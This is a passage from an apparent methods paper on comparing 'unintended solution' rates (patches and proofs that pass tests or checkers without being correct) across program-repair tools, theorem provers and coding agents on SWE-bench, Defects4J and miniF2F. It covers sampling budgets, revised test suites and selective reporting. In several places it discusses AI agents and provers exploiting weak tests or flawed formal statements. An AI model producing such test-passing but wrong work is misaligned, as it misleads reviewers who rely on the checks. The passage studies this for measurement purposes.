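The number of accepted patches reviewers are willing to read is a second budget. For CodeT5, the first accepted patch was correct for 50 of the 96 bugs that had one. If reviewers kept reading until they found a correct patch or ran out, they fixed 73 bugs but read 730 patches. Correct fixes per patch read fell from 52% to 10% for CodeT5, and from 57% to 8% for RewardRepair. With the same patches, RewardRepair therefore looks more precise than CodeT5 if reviewers read one patch per bug, and less precise if they keep reading.

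With training data, candidates and tests all equal, these results also allow a small check of the dose-response claim. The share of bugs whose first accepted patch was wrong ranged from 38% to 53% across the nine systems. Systems with accepted patches for more bugs tended to have higher shares (a correlation of about 0.5, calculated from Zhong and colleagues' counts). Nine systems are too few to rule out chance, and the stronger systems still solved a different set of bugs. This pattern is also much weaker than the effect of reading more patches from any one system.

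The order in which people see accepted patches also matters. Long and Rinard imagined a developer who reads up to ten accepted patches per defect and stops at a correct one. Excluding defects in the PHP interpreter, this developer would find correct patches for 5 defects after reading 45 patches in Prophet's order in the standard search space, but for about 2 defects after reading 76 of the same patches in random order. A newer tool with a better ranking can therefore have a lower unintended-solution rate even if it generates the same candidates as the old one.

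Wang and colleagues compared two ways of scoring N sampled answers to mathematical problems. Best-of-N scores only the answer that a separate model rates highest, while pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the N answers is right. Pass@N gave much higher accuracy by the automatic check, but a larger share of its successes rested on flawed reasoning, and much of its advantage disappeared when people read the solutions. This is plausible because one lucky guess among hundreds of samples counts as a success under pass@N, but under best-of-N it counts only if the scoring model rates it highest. If an old tool has a best-of-N result and a new one has a pass@N result, the difference in their rates may come entirely from the scoring.

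### Pass@k and loophole proofs

Theorem provers usually have scores of the same kind. A prover's pass@k is the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts gives a proof that the checker accepts. The attempts may also include loophole proofs, the prover's unintended solutions. If each attempt on a theorem has an independent chance q of producing one, the chance of at least one in k attempts is

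1 − (1 − q)^k.

For q = 0.001 this is:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one loophole proof |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 32 | 3% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 2,100 | 88% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% |

A flaw that appears on average eight times in 8,192 attempts will almost certainly appear at least once in a test of that size, but a test with 32 attempts would usually miss it.

The effect on a prover's results depends on whether it can also find an intended proof. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one. If the prover stops at its first accepted proof, that proof is a loophole 9% of the time at any budget, as in the formula for a single task. If researchers instead read all the accepted proofs to look for an intended one, the chance that they find only loopholes is (1 − 0.01)^k − (1 − 0.011)^k. That is 2% at 32 attempts and 3.5% at 100, but practically zero at 8,192. If the prover has no chance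 of finding an intended proof, reading more proofs doesn't help, and the figures in the table apply in full. Large budgets are therefore most dangerous on problems beyond the prover's ability and on formal statements that can be proved only through a flaw.

How fast the rate grows with k also depends on whether flaws are easy to find in a few statements or hard to find in many, and an average value of q hides this difference. Suppose one statement in a hundred has a flaw that a tenth of all attempts exploit, and the others have none. The average is still 0.001. But after 32 attempts per statement, the prover has found a loophole proof for almost every flawed statement, which is about 1% of the benchmark, and the figure is still 1% after 8,192 attempts.

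Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as oracles that never accept a wrong solution, so the limit they found on resampling with tests does not apply. It does apply when the formal statement is wrong, as in the Olympiad problem, because the checker can then accept a proof that doesn't solve the intended problem.

Provers' reported budgets differ by several orders of magnitude. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ProofAug*, present a method that takes a proof written by a language model, keeps the parts that check, and fills the gaps with automatic proof tools. Their paper contains the following results on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems:

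| System | Proof assistant | Problems proved | Model queries per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (1.5B version) | Lean | 44.3% | 1 |
| The same, with ProofAug | Lean | 50.4% | 1 |
| ProofAug | Isabelle | 52.5% | up to 100 |
| Subgoal-XL | Isabelle | 56.1% | 16,384 |
| ProofAug, several prompting strategies | Isabelle | 61.9% | up to 1,700 |
| The same, on a corrected version of the problems | Isabelle | 66.0% | up to 2,100 |

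Part of the rise in the table's percentages comes from larger budgets, and the last increase also involves corrected problems, so the rise should not be read as improved ability alone. The 61.9% and 66.0% figures are totals over several strategies, not the pass@k of any single method.

The advantage of one method over another also changes with the budget. ProofAug's advantage over an earlier way of combining language models and proof tools fell from 7.8 percentage points with one query to 4.1 with ten and 3.3 with a hundred. More attempts can therefore narrow the difference in strength between two methods, which makes any effect of strength on unintended solutions harder to detect.

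Evaluating provers at the same k can also take a long time. Lample and colleagues reported pass@64 on miniF2F. On an academic group's hardware, one run through the test problems can take a day, so 64 runs would take 64 days. A group that can run only pass@1 cannot fairly compare its results, including its unintended-solution rate, with those published at pass@64, because the published figures include everything that 63 more attempts would add.

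### How to match budgets

The simplest approach is to give both tools the same number of samples. This shows what each tool does with N tries and suits tools that work in similar ways, but tools from different generations often work differently. Some of the provers that Liu and colleagues survey generate a complete proof with each language model query, and others generate a single tactic, so a hundred queries may produce a hundred proofs or part of one. ProofAug also does much of its work in automatic proof tools, and a count of model queries leaves that out. In SPR and Prophet, one candidate template can stand for many concrete patches.

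Researchers can avoid the problem of units by fixing the processor hours or the money spent per task, including the time for running tests and checking proofs. This comes closest to what a user cares about, but it makes the comparison depend on hardware and prices. Twelve hours on a current machine produces far more candidates than it did when Long and Rinard ran their experiment, so an old tool's published result and a new tool's result can have the same time limit but different effective budgets. Running both tools on the same machine removes this difference. A fixed amount of money also gives more samples to the tool that costs less per sample. If the new model costs a tenth as much per sample, it gets ten times as many samples, and some of the resulting change in the rate comes from the extra samples.

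Either method compares systems at only one point, and the model results in Stroebl and colleagues' study show that one point may not be typical. Zhong and colleagues recommend explaining the choice of candidate number and comparing systems at several numbers. Reporting the unintended-solution rate at every budget up to the largest is better still.

For tools that draw independent samples, the whole curve costs no more than its last point. Suppose a tool has made n attempts at a task, and s of them passed the checker, of which v were unintended. In a random selection of k of these attempts, the chance that at least one passed is

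P(k) = 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In random order, each accepted attempt is equally likely to come first, so the first one is unintended with probability v/s. The rate per accepted solution at budget k is then the sum of P(k) × v/s over all tasks with an accepted attempt, divided by the sum of P(k) over the same tasks. This requires someone to judge every accepted attempt, or a random sample of them for each task, which is usually the expensive part. Tools that search a tree or revise earlier attempts have no random order. For them, researchers can record when each accepted solution appeared and cut the record off at different budgets.

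It helps to plot the unintended-solution rate twice, once against the budget and once against the share of tasks solved. Suppose a newer tool only searches faster, so that each of its candidates is twice as likely as before to be correct and twice as likely to be unintended. Its rate will look higher than the old tool's at most points in the invented example when plotted against the budget. The two curves will nearly coincide when plotted against the share of tasks solved, because the new tool reaches the same share with fewer candidates. If the new curve is clearly above or below the old one in the second plot, something other than the amount of search has changed.

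The old tool often no longer runs, and only its result at one budget is available. Researchers can still limit the new tool to that budget. If the published limit was ten candidates, they can use the new tool's first ten, or average over random selections of ten if the order carries no information.

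## Revised test suites

Two tools with the same budget may still be evaluated on different tests, because researchers and benchmark maintainers keep revising test suites. A revision can change an unintended-solution rate in two ways. It can change which patches are accepted, and when researchers run strengthened tests on accepted patches, it can also change which of those patches count as unintended.

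Stronger tests raise the measured rate of unintended solutions when researchers use them to audit accepted patches, but lower the true rate when the benchmark uses them to decide acceptance. Suppose a tool submits 100 patches, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and the benchmark's tests accept half of the wrong ones. The tool then has 80 accepted patches, 20 of them unintended, so its true rate is 25%. A researcher whose extra tests expose 4 of the 20 will report 5%, and one whose extra tests expose 16 will report 20%. If the benchmark then adopts the stronger tests, only 64 of the same patches pass, 4 of them unintended, and the true rate drops to about 6%.

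A rate measured with later tests is not comparable with one measured with earlier tests, as studies of SWE-bench Verified illustrate. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) examined an early agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, and judged 25 of its 112 accepted patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete, not counting those that copied a solution leaked in the issue text. Wang and colleagues found a rate of 7.8% for three later agents by running more of each project's own tests. A 2026 study of 30 agents found 19.8% using newly generated tests. Because each study looked for errors in a different way, these figures can't be read as a trend.

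### One set of patches, several test suites

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the 19.8% in *SWE-ABS*, where they also measured how much the choice of tests matters. They ran two sets of added tests on the 11,041 patches that the 30 top-ranked agents had got accepted on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025.

One set came from an earlier paper, *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o wrote new tests, and the researchers ran them on agents' patches and on the reference fix, the change the software's developers made. When the results differed, two researchers decided whether the original tests had missed something.

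They built the other set themselves in two stages with GPT-5. In the first stage, the model wrote tests from the issue, the reference fix and the original tests, then loosened any that depended on details of the reference fix. In the second, a program analysis found the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model added tests for those lines that no test had reached.

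A test can run a line without detecting an error in it, so the second stage checked the tests against deliberately altered fixes. For each task, GPT-5 wrote up to two mutants, variants of the reference fix meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the original tests. Three model votes decided whether each mutant behaved differently from the reference fix. If a wrong mutant passed the current tests, the model added a test to reject it. If an equivalent mutant failed, the model loosened the test responsible.

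| Added tests | Tasks with a rejected patch | Accepted patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) |
| SWE-ABS, first generated tests | 190 | about 1,550 (14%) |
| SWE-ABS, after the first stage | 198 | about 1,700 (15%) |
| SWE-ABS, after both stages | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) |

(The two middle rows are calculated from the average fall in the agents' scores.)

Every row covers the same patches, so the agents cannot explain any of the difference. An audit that used UTBoost for an old generation and SWE-ABS for a new one could have shown a twentyfold rise in the rate with no change in the patches.

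Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. One agent's patch for Sphinx, a documentation generator, turned the valid Python expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is a syntax error, and the original tests did not include an empty tuple. Other rejections are debatable. For a Django issue about passing a database password through an environment variable, 25 accepted patches failed a new test because they did not convert the password to text. The original tests used only text passwords, and Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention any other kind.

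UTBoost's low figure may partly reflect the age of its tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues used patches from late 2024 and could flag a task only if some agent's accepted patch behaved differently from the reference fix. They found 26 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and their tests rejected 92 of the 584 accepted patches for those tasks (16%). On the 2025 agents' patches, the tests caught errors on only 10 tasks. The newer agents may have stopped making their predecessors' mistakes and started making others that the tests were not written to catch, so a test suite built from one generation's errors can favour the next generation.

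The software that reads the test results can also change. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's log reader misread test names that ran over two lines, and so corrupted the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting the error exposed 79 patches that the benchmark had wrongly marked as passing, almost as many as the new tests did.

### Tests that were too narrow

A stronger suite can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their new tests by hand and found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference fix. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain values. The reference fix also shortened the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required this, although the issue was only about the crash.

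They rewrote the tests for these tasks before calculating the 19.8%. If they had left out the 53 tasks instead, the new tests would have rejected 1,683 patches, or 15.2%. Almost a quarter of all rejections therefore come from tasks whose tests needed repair.

The paper treats 53 out of 500 as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks whose tests were faulty before the repair. The unintended-solution rate depends instead on the share of rejected patches that are correct. Yu, Cao and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, but their scheme sorted errors by type and had no category for a correct patch.

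The new tests changed the rank of all 30 agents. TRAE fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Rank changes are a poor measure of a suite's effect, though, because the 30 agents' original scores all lay within 8.4 percentage points. UTBoost's tests changed the rank of 24 of the 30 agents while rejecting only 1% of their patches.

Yu, Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise on SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. They sampled 150 tasks that at least one agent had solved. On 97 of those tasks, their tests rejected at least one patch that the original tests had accepted. Agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified. Harder tasks evidently do not have stronger tests, so moving to a harder benchmark does not remove the problem.

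### Do higher-scoring agents lose fewer patches?

*SWE-ABS* regrades every agent with the same suite, which removes the tests as a confound and allows a fairer check of the dose-response claim. Rates calculated from the paper's full results show that the new tests reject 18.5% of the accepted patches from the ten highest-scoring agents, 19.8% from the middle ten and 21.2% from the bottom ten. Individual agents vary much more, from 14.4% to 25.9%, and the best and worst original scores are close together, so this is weak evidence that the rejection rate falls as scores rise.

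The paper also regrades 29 language models that worked with only a command-line shell. Their original scores range from 8% to 74%, and grouping them by score gives the following rates:

| Original score | Models | Rejected, per accepted patch | Rejected, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 4 | 22% | 16% |
| 60–70% | 9 | 27% | 17% |
| 50–60% | 7 | 26% | 15% |
| Below 35% | 9 | 28% | 5% |

The rate per accepted patch is nearly flat up to a score of 70% and lower for the four best models. The rate per task is about three times as high for the best models as for the weakest, because the weakest had so few patches accepted. Neither column supports the idea that a stronger model's accepted patches are more likely to be wrong, at least over this range and as judged by these tests.

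Four products appear in the top 30 with more than one release, which comes closer to a comparison of generations:

| Product | Earliest release listed | Latest release listed |
|---|---|---|
| TRAE | 23.2% (May 2025) | 21.1% (September 2025) |
| Warp | 25.9% (June 2025) | 17.7% (September 2025) |
| Refact.ai | 22.2% (May 2025) | 21.5% (June 2025) |
| Prometheus | 21.3% (September 2025) | 21.5% (October 2025) |

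All four products' original scores rose by 3 to 8 points between these releases. Each release has only 350 to 400 accepted patches, so chance could easily explain the changes in every product's rate except Warp's.

A common suite leaves other confounds in place. Stronger agents solve a different set of tasks, and an agent that remembers the reference fix from its training would do well on tests written around that fix. Results also depend on which model writes the tests. When Yu, Cao and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4.7 as the test writer on 50 tasks, the tests still caught patches on 31 tasks, but the average fall in score shrank from 19.4 to 15.9 points. That 3.5-point difference is larger than the gap of about one point between the best ten and the worst ten agents on the same measure. An agent that runs on GPT-5 might also miss the same cases as tests GPT-5 wrote, although the agents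 in the top 30 that used it do not consistently lose fewer patches.

### Different behaviour and wrong behaviour

Running more of a project's existing tests can change the result. The usual SWE-bench run includes only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. The 7.8% figure from Wang and colleagues covers accepted patches that fail the omitted tests. They excluded tests of coding style and tests that failed at random.

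PatchDiff is a tool that looks for differences between an accepted patch and the reference fix. It traces calls from the project's tests to the code that either patch changed, then prompts a language model to write tests that one patch passes and the other fails. It keeps a test only if one patch passes in all 20 runs and the other fails at least once. PatchDiff found such a test for 29.6% of the accepted patches. Running all of the developers' tests would have missed more than four fifths of those patches.

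But an issue rarely specifies everything a program should do, so a patch can differ from the reference fix without being wrong. One issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, was about a crash when users saved a figure in Python's own storage format. An agent prevented the crash by removing the figure's canvas when saving and leaving it empty when loading. With the reference fix, the canvas is still available after loading. Neither the agent nor a reviewer can tell from the issue whether the canvas should be available.

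Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Of the 4 correct patches, two differed only because the reference fix included changes unrelated to the issue, and two differed only on invalid inputs, for which the program's behaviour is undefined.

About 11% of all accepted patches are certainly wrong, if the sample is typical and patches that fail the omitted tests are included. If Wang and colleagues had also counted the undecided patches as wrong, the figure would have been about 31%. Measured rates could therefore differ nearly threefold between generations, without any change in the agents, if a comparison counted every difference as an error for one generation and only definite errors for another.

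### The present standing of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding agents. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) counts 133 entries on its leaderboard by September 2025, 74 of them from industry. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and many Chinese developers of open-weight models competed on it for small leads.

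OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models had seen some of the solutions in training and that many tests rejected correct patches. The company had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, such as a function name that the issue never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue did not ask for.

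The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, although The Decoder applied it to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, the audit was suited to finding overly strict tests but could easily miss weak ones, which are more likely to occur in tasks that models pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while a review by AI agents under human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 65% of sampled Pro tasks on which SWE-ABS rejected a patch. OpenAI reviewed only tasks that an initial filter had flagged and looked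 for flaws serious enough to break a task, whereas *SWE-ABS* counted a task if even one patch was rejected.

Overly strict tests change the unintended-solution rate by removing correct patches from its denominator. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measures this strictness most directly. It used two language models to judge whether each task's tests demanded something that a competent developer could not infer from the task description. In one flagged task, Django crashed when a user submitted a date with a very large year. The issue asked only for the crash to be fixed, but the test required the fix to return exactly the text "0-0-0".

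Both models flagged 23% of Verified tasks and 35% of Pro tasks. They flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had identified as too strict and 4% of the tasks known to be fine. Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in Verified and regraded 2,186 failed patches from the 30 best submissions. Of these, 61% now passed, adding 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission.

Some of those patches may be incorrect. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed, so some of the gain may come from making tests easier. Even if the whole gain came from correct patches, the unintended-solution rate would fall only modestly. An average agent in *SWE-ABS* had 368 accepted patches, and the new tests rejected 73 of them (20%). Adding 45 correct patches would lower that rate to 18%.

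Researchers still use the benchmark's archive of submitted patches. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu used the results of 155 submissions to Verified. That month, Ganhotra (2026) argued in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### Regrading archived patches with one suite

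The remedy is to grade every generation's saved patches with the same tests. This is possible even when the tools no longer run or were never public, and it is fairly cheap. Yu, Cao and colleagues spent about $1,250 on model use to write tests for all 500 tasks, and did not need to rerun any agent.

The archive should include failed patches as well as accepted ones. Scores could only fall in *SWE-ABS*, which regraded only accepted patches, and could only rise in Aggarwal and Hu's study, which regraded only failed ones. Both kinds are needed to calculate an unintended-solution rate if the new suite also changes which patches count as accepted. Missing submissions can also bias the comparison. Yu, Zhu and colleagues had to leave out agents whose developers had not published their patches, and those agents may not be typical.

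The tests should not favour any generation. Researchers can write them from the reference fix and deliberately wrong variants, as in *SWE-ABS*, or from errors found in the patches of all generations. Tests based only on the old tools' errors would repeat UTBoost's problem. The test environment and the software that reads the results also have to be the same for every patch.

Regrading works best where the tools never saw the tests, as on SWE-bench. Classic repair tools such as GenProg and Prophet use the tests during their search, so with stronger tests from the start, a tool might have rejected a faulty patch and found a correct one. Researchers can use new tests to check the existing patches, but they have to rerun the tools to learn how a stronger suite changes their rate of unintended solutions.

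Finally, a fair comparison requires measuring how often the common suite rejects correct patches from each generation. Suppose 10% of the accepted patches from both an old and a new tool are wrong, and the suite catches 80% of the wrong ones. If it also rejects 2% of the old tool's correct patches and 8% of the new tool's, the measured rates of unintended solutions are about 10% and 15%. The new tool looks worse, perhaps only because its correct patches differ more from the reference fix.

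To find these false rejections, reviewers can read a random sample of rejected patches from each generation without knowing which tool wrote them. Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If 10 of 100 sampled rejections are mistakes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17%. Reviewers should also read some patches that passed, because the suite will have missed some errors, possibly more in one generation than in another. Researchers can then use both error rates to correct the measured rates.

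## Changed bug datasets and selectively reported subsets

Two generations of search tools aren't comparable if they worked on different tasks, even if they were graded with the same tests. Benchmark maintainers add and withdraw tasks, and researchers often run or report only part of a benchmark.

GenProg's benchmark is an early case. In 2012, GenProg's developers ran the tool on 105 defects from large C programs and reported accepted patches for 55, most of which were later found to be incorrect. Long and Rinard examined the commit logs and concluded that 36 of the 105 were deliberate changes to what the programs did, not defects. They tested SPR and Prophet on the remaining 69.

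A tool that mostly rearranges existing code is unlikely to write a new feature, so any patch it gets accepted on such a task is probably unintended. Removing the 36 tasks should therefore lower the share of accepted solutions that are unintended. The recount also changes success rates. Prophet's first accepted patch was correct for 15 defects, which is 22% of 69 but would be 14% of 105 if it had failed on all 36 removed tasks. We can't tell from GenProg's total of 55 patches how many were for the removed tasks, so it may have patched as few as 19 (28%) or as many as 55 (80%) of the remaining 69 defects.

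### Defects4J's changing list

Defects4J, the usual benchmark for Java repair tools, has more than doubled in size:

| List | Bugs | Projects | Share from the Closure compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial version | 357 | 5 | 37% |
| Used in the first large repair experiment | 224 | 4 | 0% |
| After the addition of Mockito | 395 | 6 | 34% |
| Version 2.0.0 | 835 | 17 | 21% |
| Version 3.0.1 | 854 | 17 | 20% |

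The maintainers also deprecate (withdraw) bugs that they can no longer reproduce because newer versions of Java behave differently. The Defects4J list for Java 8 has 835 active bugs and 29 deprecated ones, and the list for version 3.0.1 has 854 active and 10 deprecated, so both cover the same 864 numbered bugs. The counts differ because the maintainers reinstated 24 bugs from one project, Commons Collections, and deprecated five others.

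Deprecation has little effect on comparisons with older studies, since 388 of the 395 bugs in the six-project list are still active. Additions matter more because those 388 bugs are now only 45% of the benchmark, so a new tool's result on the full list mostly reflects bugs that the older tools were never run on. The maintainers don't renumber bugs, so anyone with results for each bug can pick out the ones that two lists share.

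Martinez, Xuan and colleagues ran the first large experiment, reported in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2017). They left out all 133 Closure bugs because Closure's tests use scripts instead of the standard format that their platform could run. Three tools produced 84 patches for 47 of the other 224 bugs. Martinez and colleagues judged 11 patches correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide about 12, so between 73% and 87% of the patches were unintended.

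Later researchers often used a list of the same size. In *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools*, Durieux and Martinez (2019) found Defects4J results for 22 tools. Twelve had been tested on 224 bugs, and the others on between 82 and 395.

Leaving out a project can push the rate in either direction, even within one benchmark. Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A critical review on the evaluation of automated program repair systems*, reprint a table of correct and incorrect patches by project. Recalculating the share of incorrect patches for three tools gives:

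| Tool | All five projects | Without Closure | Without Commons Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| ssFix | 40 of 60 (67%) | 31 of 49 (63%) | 24 of 34 (71%) |
| SimFix | 22 of 56 (39%) | 20 of 48 (42%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Hercules | 17 of 63 (27%) | 15 of 55 (27%) | 10 of 35 (29%) |

Omitting Closure makes ssFix look better and SimFix look worse. Hercules has a lower rate than SimFix in every column, but the gap is 14 percentage points without Closure and 5 without Commons Math.

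The same table shows zero correct patches on Closure for two other tools, ACS and CapGen. Durieux and Martinez list both as tested on 224 bugs, which is the size of the benchmark without Closure. So the zeros probably mean that nobody ran the tools on Closure, but a reader would take them for failures.

### Eleven tools on five benchmarks

Because so many researchers relied on Defects4J, Durieux and Martinez tested whether results on it carried over to other bugs. They built a framework, RepairThemAll, to run 11 Java repair tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks. Each of the 23,551 attempts had a two-hour limit, and together they took more than 314 days of computing time.

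| Benchmark | Bugs | Bugs with an accepted patch from any tool | Attempts that ended in an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 187 (47%) | 21% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 12 (30%) | 4% |
| IntroClassJava | 297 | 62 (21%) | 1% |
| Bugs.jar | 1,158 | 173 (15%) | 65% |
| Bears | 251 | 25 (10%) | 53% |
| All | 2,141 | 459 (21%) | 45% |

All 11 tools did significantly better on Defects4J than on the other four benchmarks combined. But two thirds of the bugs in those four come from Bugs.jar, and not every tool did best on Defects4J. The tool jMutRepair found patches for 5% of the bugs in Defects4J and 8% of those in IntroClassJava, a collection of small student programs.

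Durieux and Martinez offer three possible explanations and find it most plausible that developers had debugged and tuned their tools on Defects4J. The error rates support this in part. About 12.7% of attempts on Defects4J produced a patch, compared with 2.4% on Bugs.jar. Excluding attempts that ended in an error, the figures are 16% and 7%, so errors explain much of the fivefold gap but not all of it. Liu and colleagues had the same trouble running three tools on Bugs.jar and Bears, and gave up partly because the tools' scripts assumed the layout of Defects4J.

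Another possible explanation is the way the maintainers prepare the bugs. They strip each developer's fix down to the changes that matter, and the code they strip out can end up in the buggy version. For one Closure bug, the buggy version already contains a method called `isNegativeZero` that the developer wrote as part of the fix. The third possibility is that Defects4J has more bugs of the kinds these tools can repair.

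The experiment counted accepted patches without judging whether they were correct, so it measures only how the task list changes the number of accepted solutions. A change in that number is enough to change the rate of unintended solutions per task. If 40% of the accepted patches from a group of tools were unintended on every benchmark, about 19% of the bugs in Defects4J and 4% of those in Bears would have an unintended patch.

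There is less evidence on the rate per accepted patch. The developers of Elixir, another Java tool, tested it on parts of two benchmarks. According to Durieux and Martinez's review, 15 of its 41 accepted patches for Defects4J (37%) and 17 of its 39 for Bugs.jar (44%) were not correct. Chance could easily explain this difference.

### Selecting bugs that suit the tool

Some developers first test a tool on bugs of the type it was built to repair. Nopol, for example, repairs faulty conditions in `if` statements. Its developers first evaluated it on 22 such bugs, and it found accepted patches for 17, of which 13 were correct. On the 224 bugs from Defects4J it found accepted patches for 35, and only 5 were confirmed as correct. The share without a confirmed correct patch therefore rose from 24% to 86% for the same tool. (Part of the rise may come from stricter judging in the second study.)

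A shorter bug list can also raise the rate per task without changing the rate per accepted patch. Elixir produced 15 unintended patches on 82 Defects4J bugs, while SimFix produced 22 on 357. Their rates per accepted patch are similar (37% and 39%), but Elixir's rate per task is three times SimFix's (18% against 6%).

Evaluations of language models often include only bugs that can be fixed by changing a single function. This tends to lower the unintended-solution rate. If a tool edits one function at a time and a bug needs changes in two, almost any patch that passes the tests will be incomplete, so excluding such bugs removes unintended solutions and hardly any intended ones.

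Liu and colleagues classified 395 Defects4J bugs by how many statements the developers changed to fix them, not by whether the fix stayed within a single function. Developers fixed 107 of the bugs (27%) by changing a single statement. The tool PraPR correctly fixed 43 bugs, and 37 of them were in this single-statement group. Restricting the evaluation to that group would therefore have kept most of PraPR's successes while removing nearly three quarters of the bugs.

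### Locations and tests supplied in advance

Researchers can also make a task easier without changing the list of bugs. A repair tool normally has to find the fault before it can fix it, but some evaluations supply the location. Durieux and Martinez excluded three tools from their experiment because they required the faulty class or method as input.

Liu and colleagues ran 11 tools with and without the exact fault locations. When TBar had to find the faults itself, it produced accepted patches for 72 bugs, but for 27 of them it had edited code in the wrong place. Nopol did so for 29 of 31. Most patches in the wrong place probably just happen to satisfy the tests, though one can occasionally be a valid alternative fix. Supplying the location prevents these patches, which should lower the unintended-solution rate. It also leads to more correct fixes. TBar correctly fixed 54 bugs when it had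 the exact locations and missed 29 of those when it didn't.

Knowing the fault's location also lets a tool achieve more within a fixed budget. TBar tried an average of 820 candidates before its first accepted patch when it had to find the fault, and 77 when it was given the location. If a study supplies locations to a new tool and compares it with published results for an old tool that had to find them, the new tool gets both advantages.

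The tests can also give a tool information it would not have had when the bug was reported. For 381 of the 395 Defects4J bugs, Liu and colleagues found tests that developers had added or updated after the report. Without these tests, SimFix correctly fixed only 2 bugs, compared with 34 in its developers' own evaluation. Such tests are almost as common in Bugs.jar (94% of bugs) and Bears (92%), so they don't explain why tools do better on Defects4J.

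### SWE-bench subsets and voluntary leaderboards

SWE-bench began with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, but most results cover either Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, or Verified, a subset of 500. Martinez and Franch studied all submissions to both leaderboards up to September 18, 2025, and found that the median entry solved 32% of the tasks on Lite and 46.6% on Verified. They suggest that Verified is easier because its creators filtered out tasks that seemed too hard or impossible.

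However, the Lite and Verified leaderboards also cover different tools and periods. Only 23 of the 88 distinct systems appear on both. Early systems were submitted to Lite, which had received no new entries since June 2025, while the number on Verified kept growing. Comparing old results on Lite with new results on Verified therefore changes both the tasks and the generation of tools. Comparing each of the 23 shared systems' results on Lite and Verified would separate the two effects, provided the same version of the system was submitted to both.

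Other researchers have made further variants. Lite-S removes problematic tasks from Lite. Lite-FIX keeps them but adds information to 45 issue descriptions, so an agent may face an easier task under the same identifier. Martinez and Franch found no explicit version numbers for SWE-bench that would help readers track such changes.

Leaderboards also include only the tools that someone chose to submit. Martinez and Franch warn that teams may test several models and submit only the best result. They contrast this with a group at Princeton University that submitted 21 entries for one simple agent, each with a different model. In addition, 18 of the 133 Verified entries do not name the language model used.

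Submitting only the best of several results can raise the unintended-solution rate per task without changing the rate per accepted patch. Suppose a team runs the same agent five times and submits the run with the most accepted patches. If the runs differ only by luck, the chosen run has more accepted patches than average, but each accepted patch is as likely to be unintended as in any other run. If the team instead chooses among models that differ in how often they exploit weak tests, choosing the highest score favours the models that exploit them more, and both rates can rise.

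Published unintended-solution rates come from an even narrower group. According to Martinez and Franch, academic software engineering teams typically separate correct patches from those that merely pass the tests, while papers aimed at AI researchers report only the share that pass. Many of the highest-scoring systems come from companies, and unless outsiders examine those systems' patches, a trend in published rates mainly reflects the tools of one research community.

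### What a missing project can hide

In this invented example, a repair tool runs on 300 bugs, a third of them from one hard project:

| | Bugs | Accepted patches | Unintended patches | Per accepted patch | Per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard project | 100 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 24% |
| Other projects | 200 | 80 | 12 | 15% | 6% |
| All | 300 | 120 | 36 | 30% | 12% |

If the developers leave out the hard project, the tool's rate halves, from 30% to 15% per accepted patch and from 12% to 6% per bug, even though the tool and the tests are unchanged. The developers may have had an innocent reason for leaving the project out, such as an unusual test format.

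A reader who sees only the results for the other projects can still work out how far the full rate could be from the reported one. Suppose a tool has A accepted solutions, U of them unintended, on the tasks it reports, and M tasks are missing. With at most one accepted solution per task, the lowest possible rate per accepted solution assumes that the tool solved every missing task as intended. The highest assumes that it got an unintended solution accepted on every one:

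U/(A + M) ≤ full rate ≤ (U + M)/(A + M).

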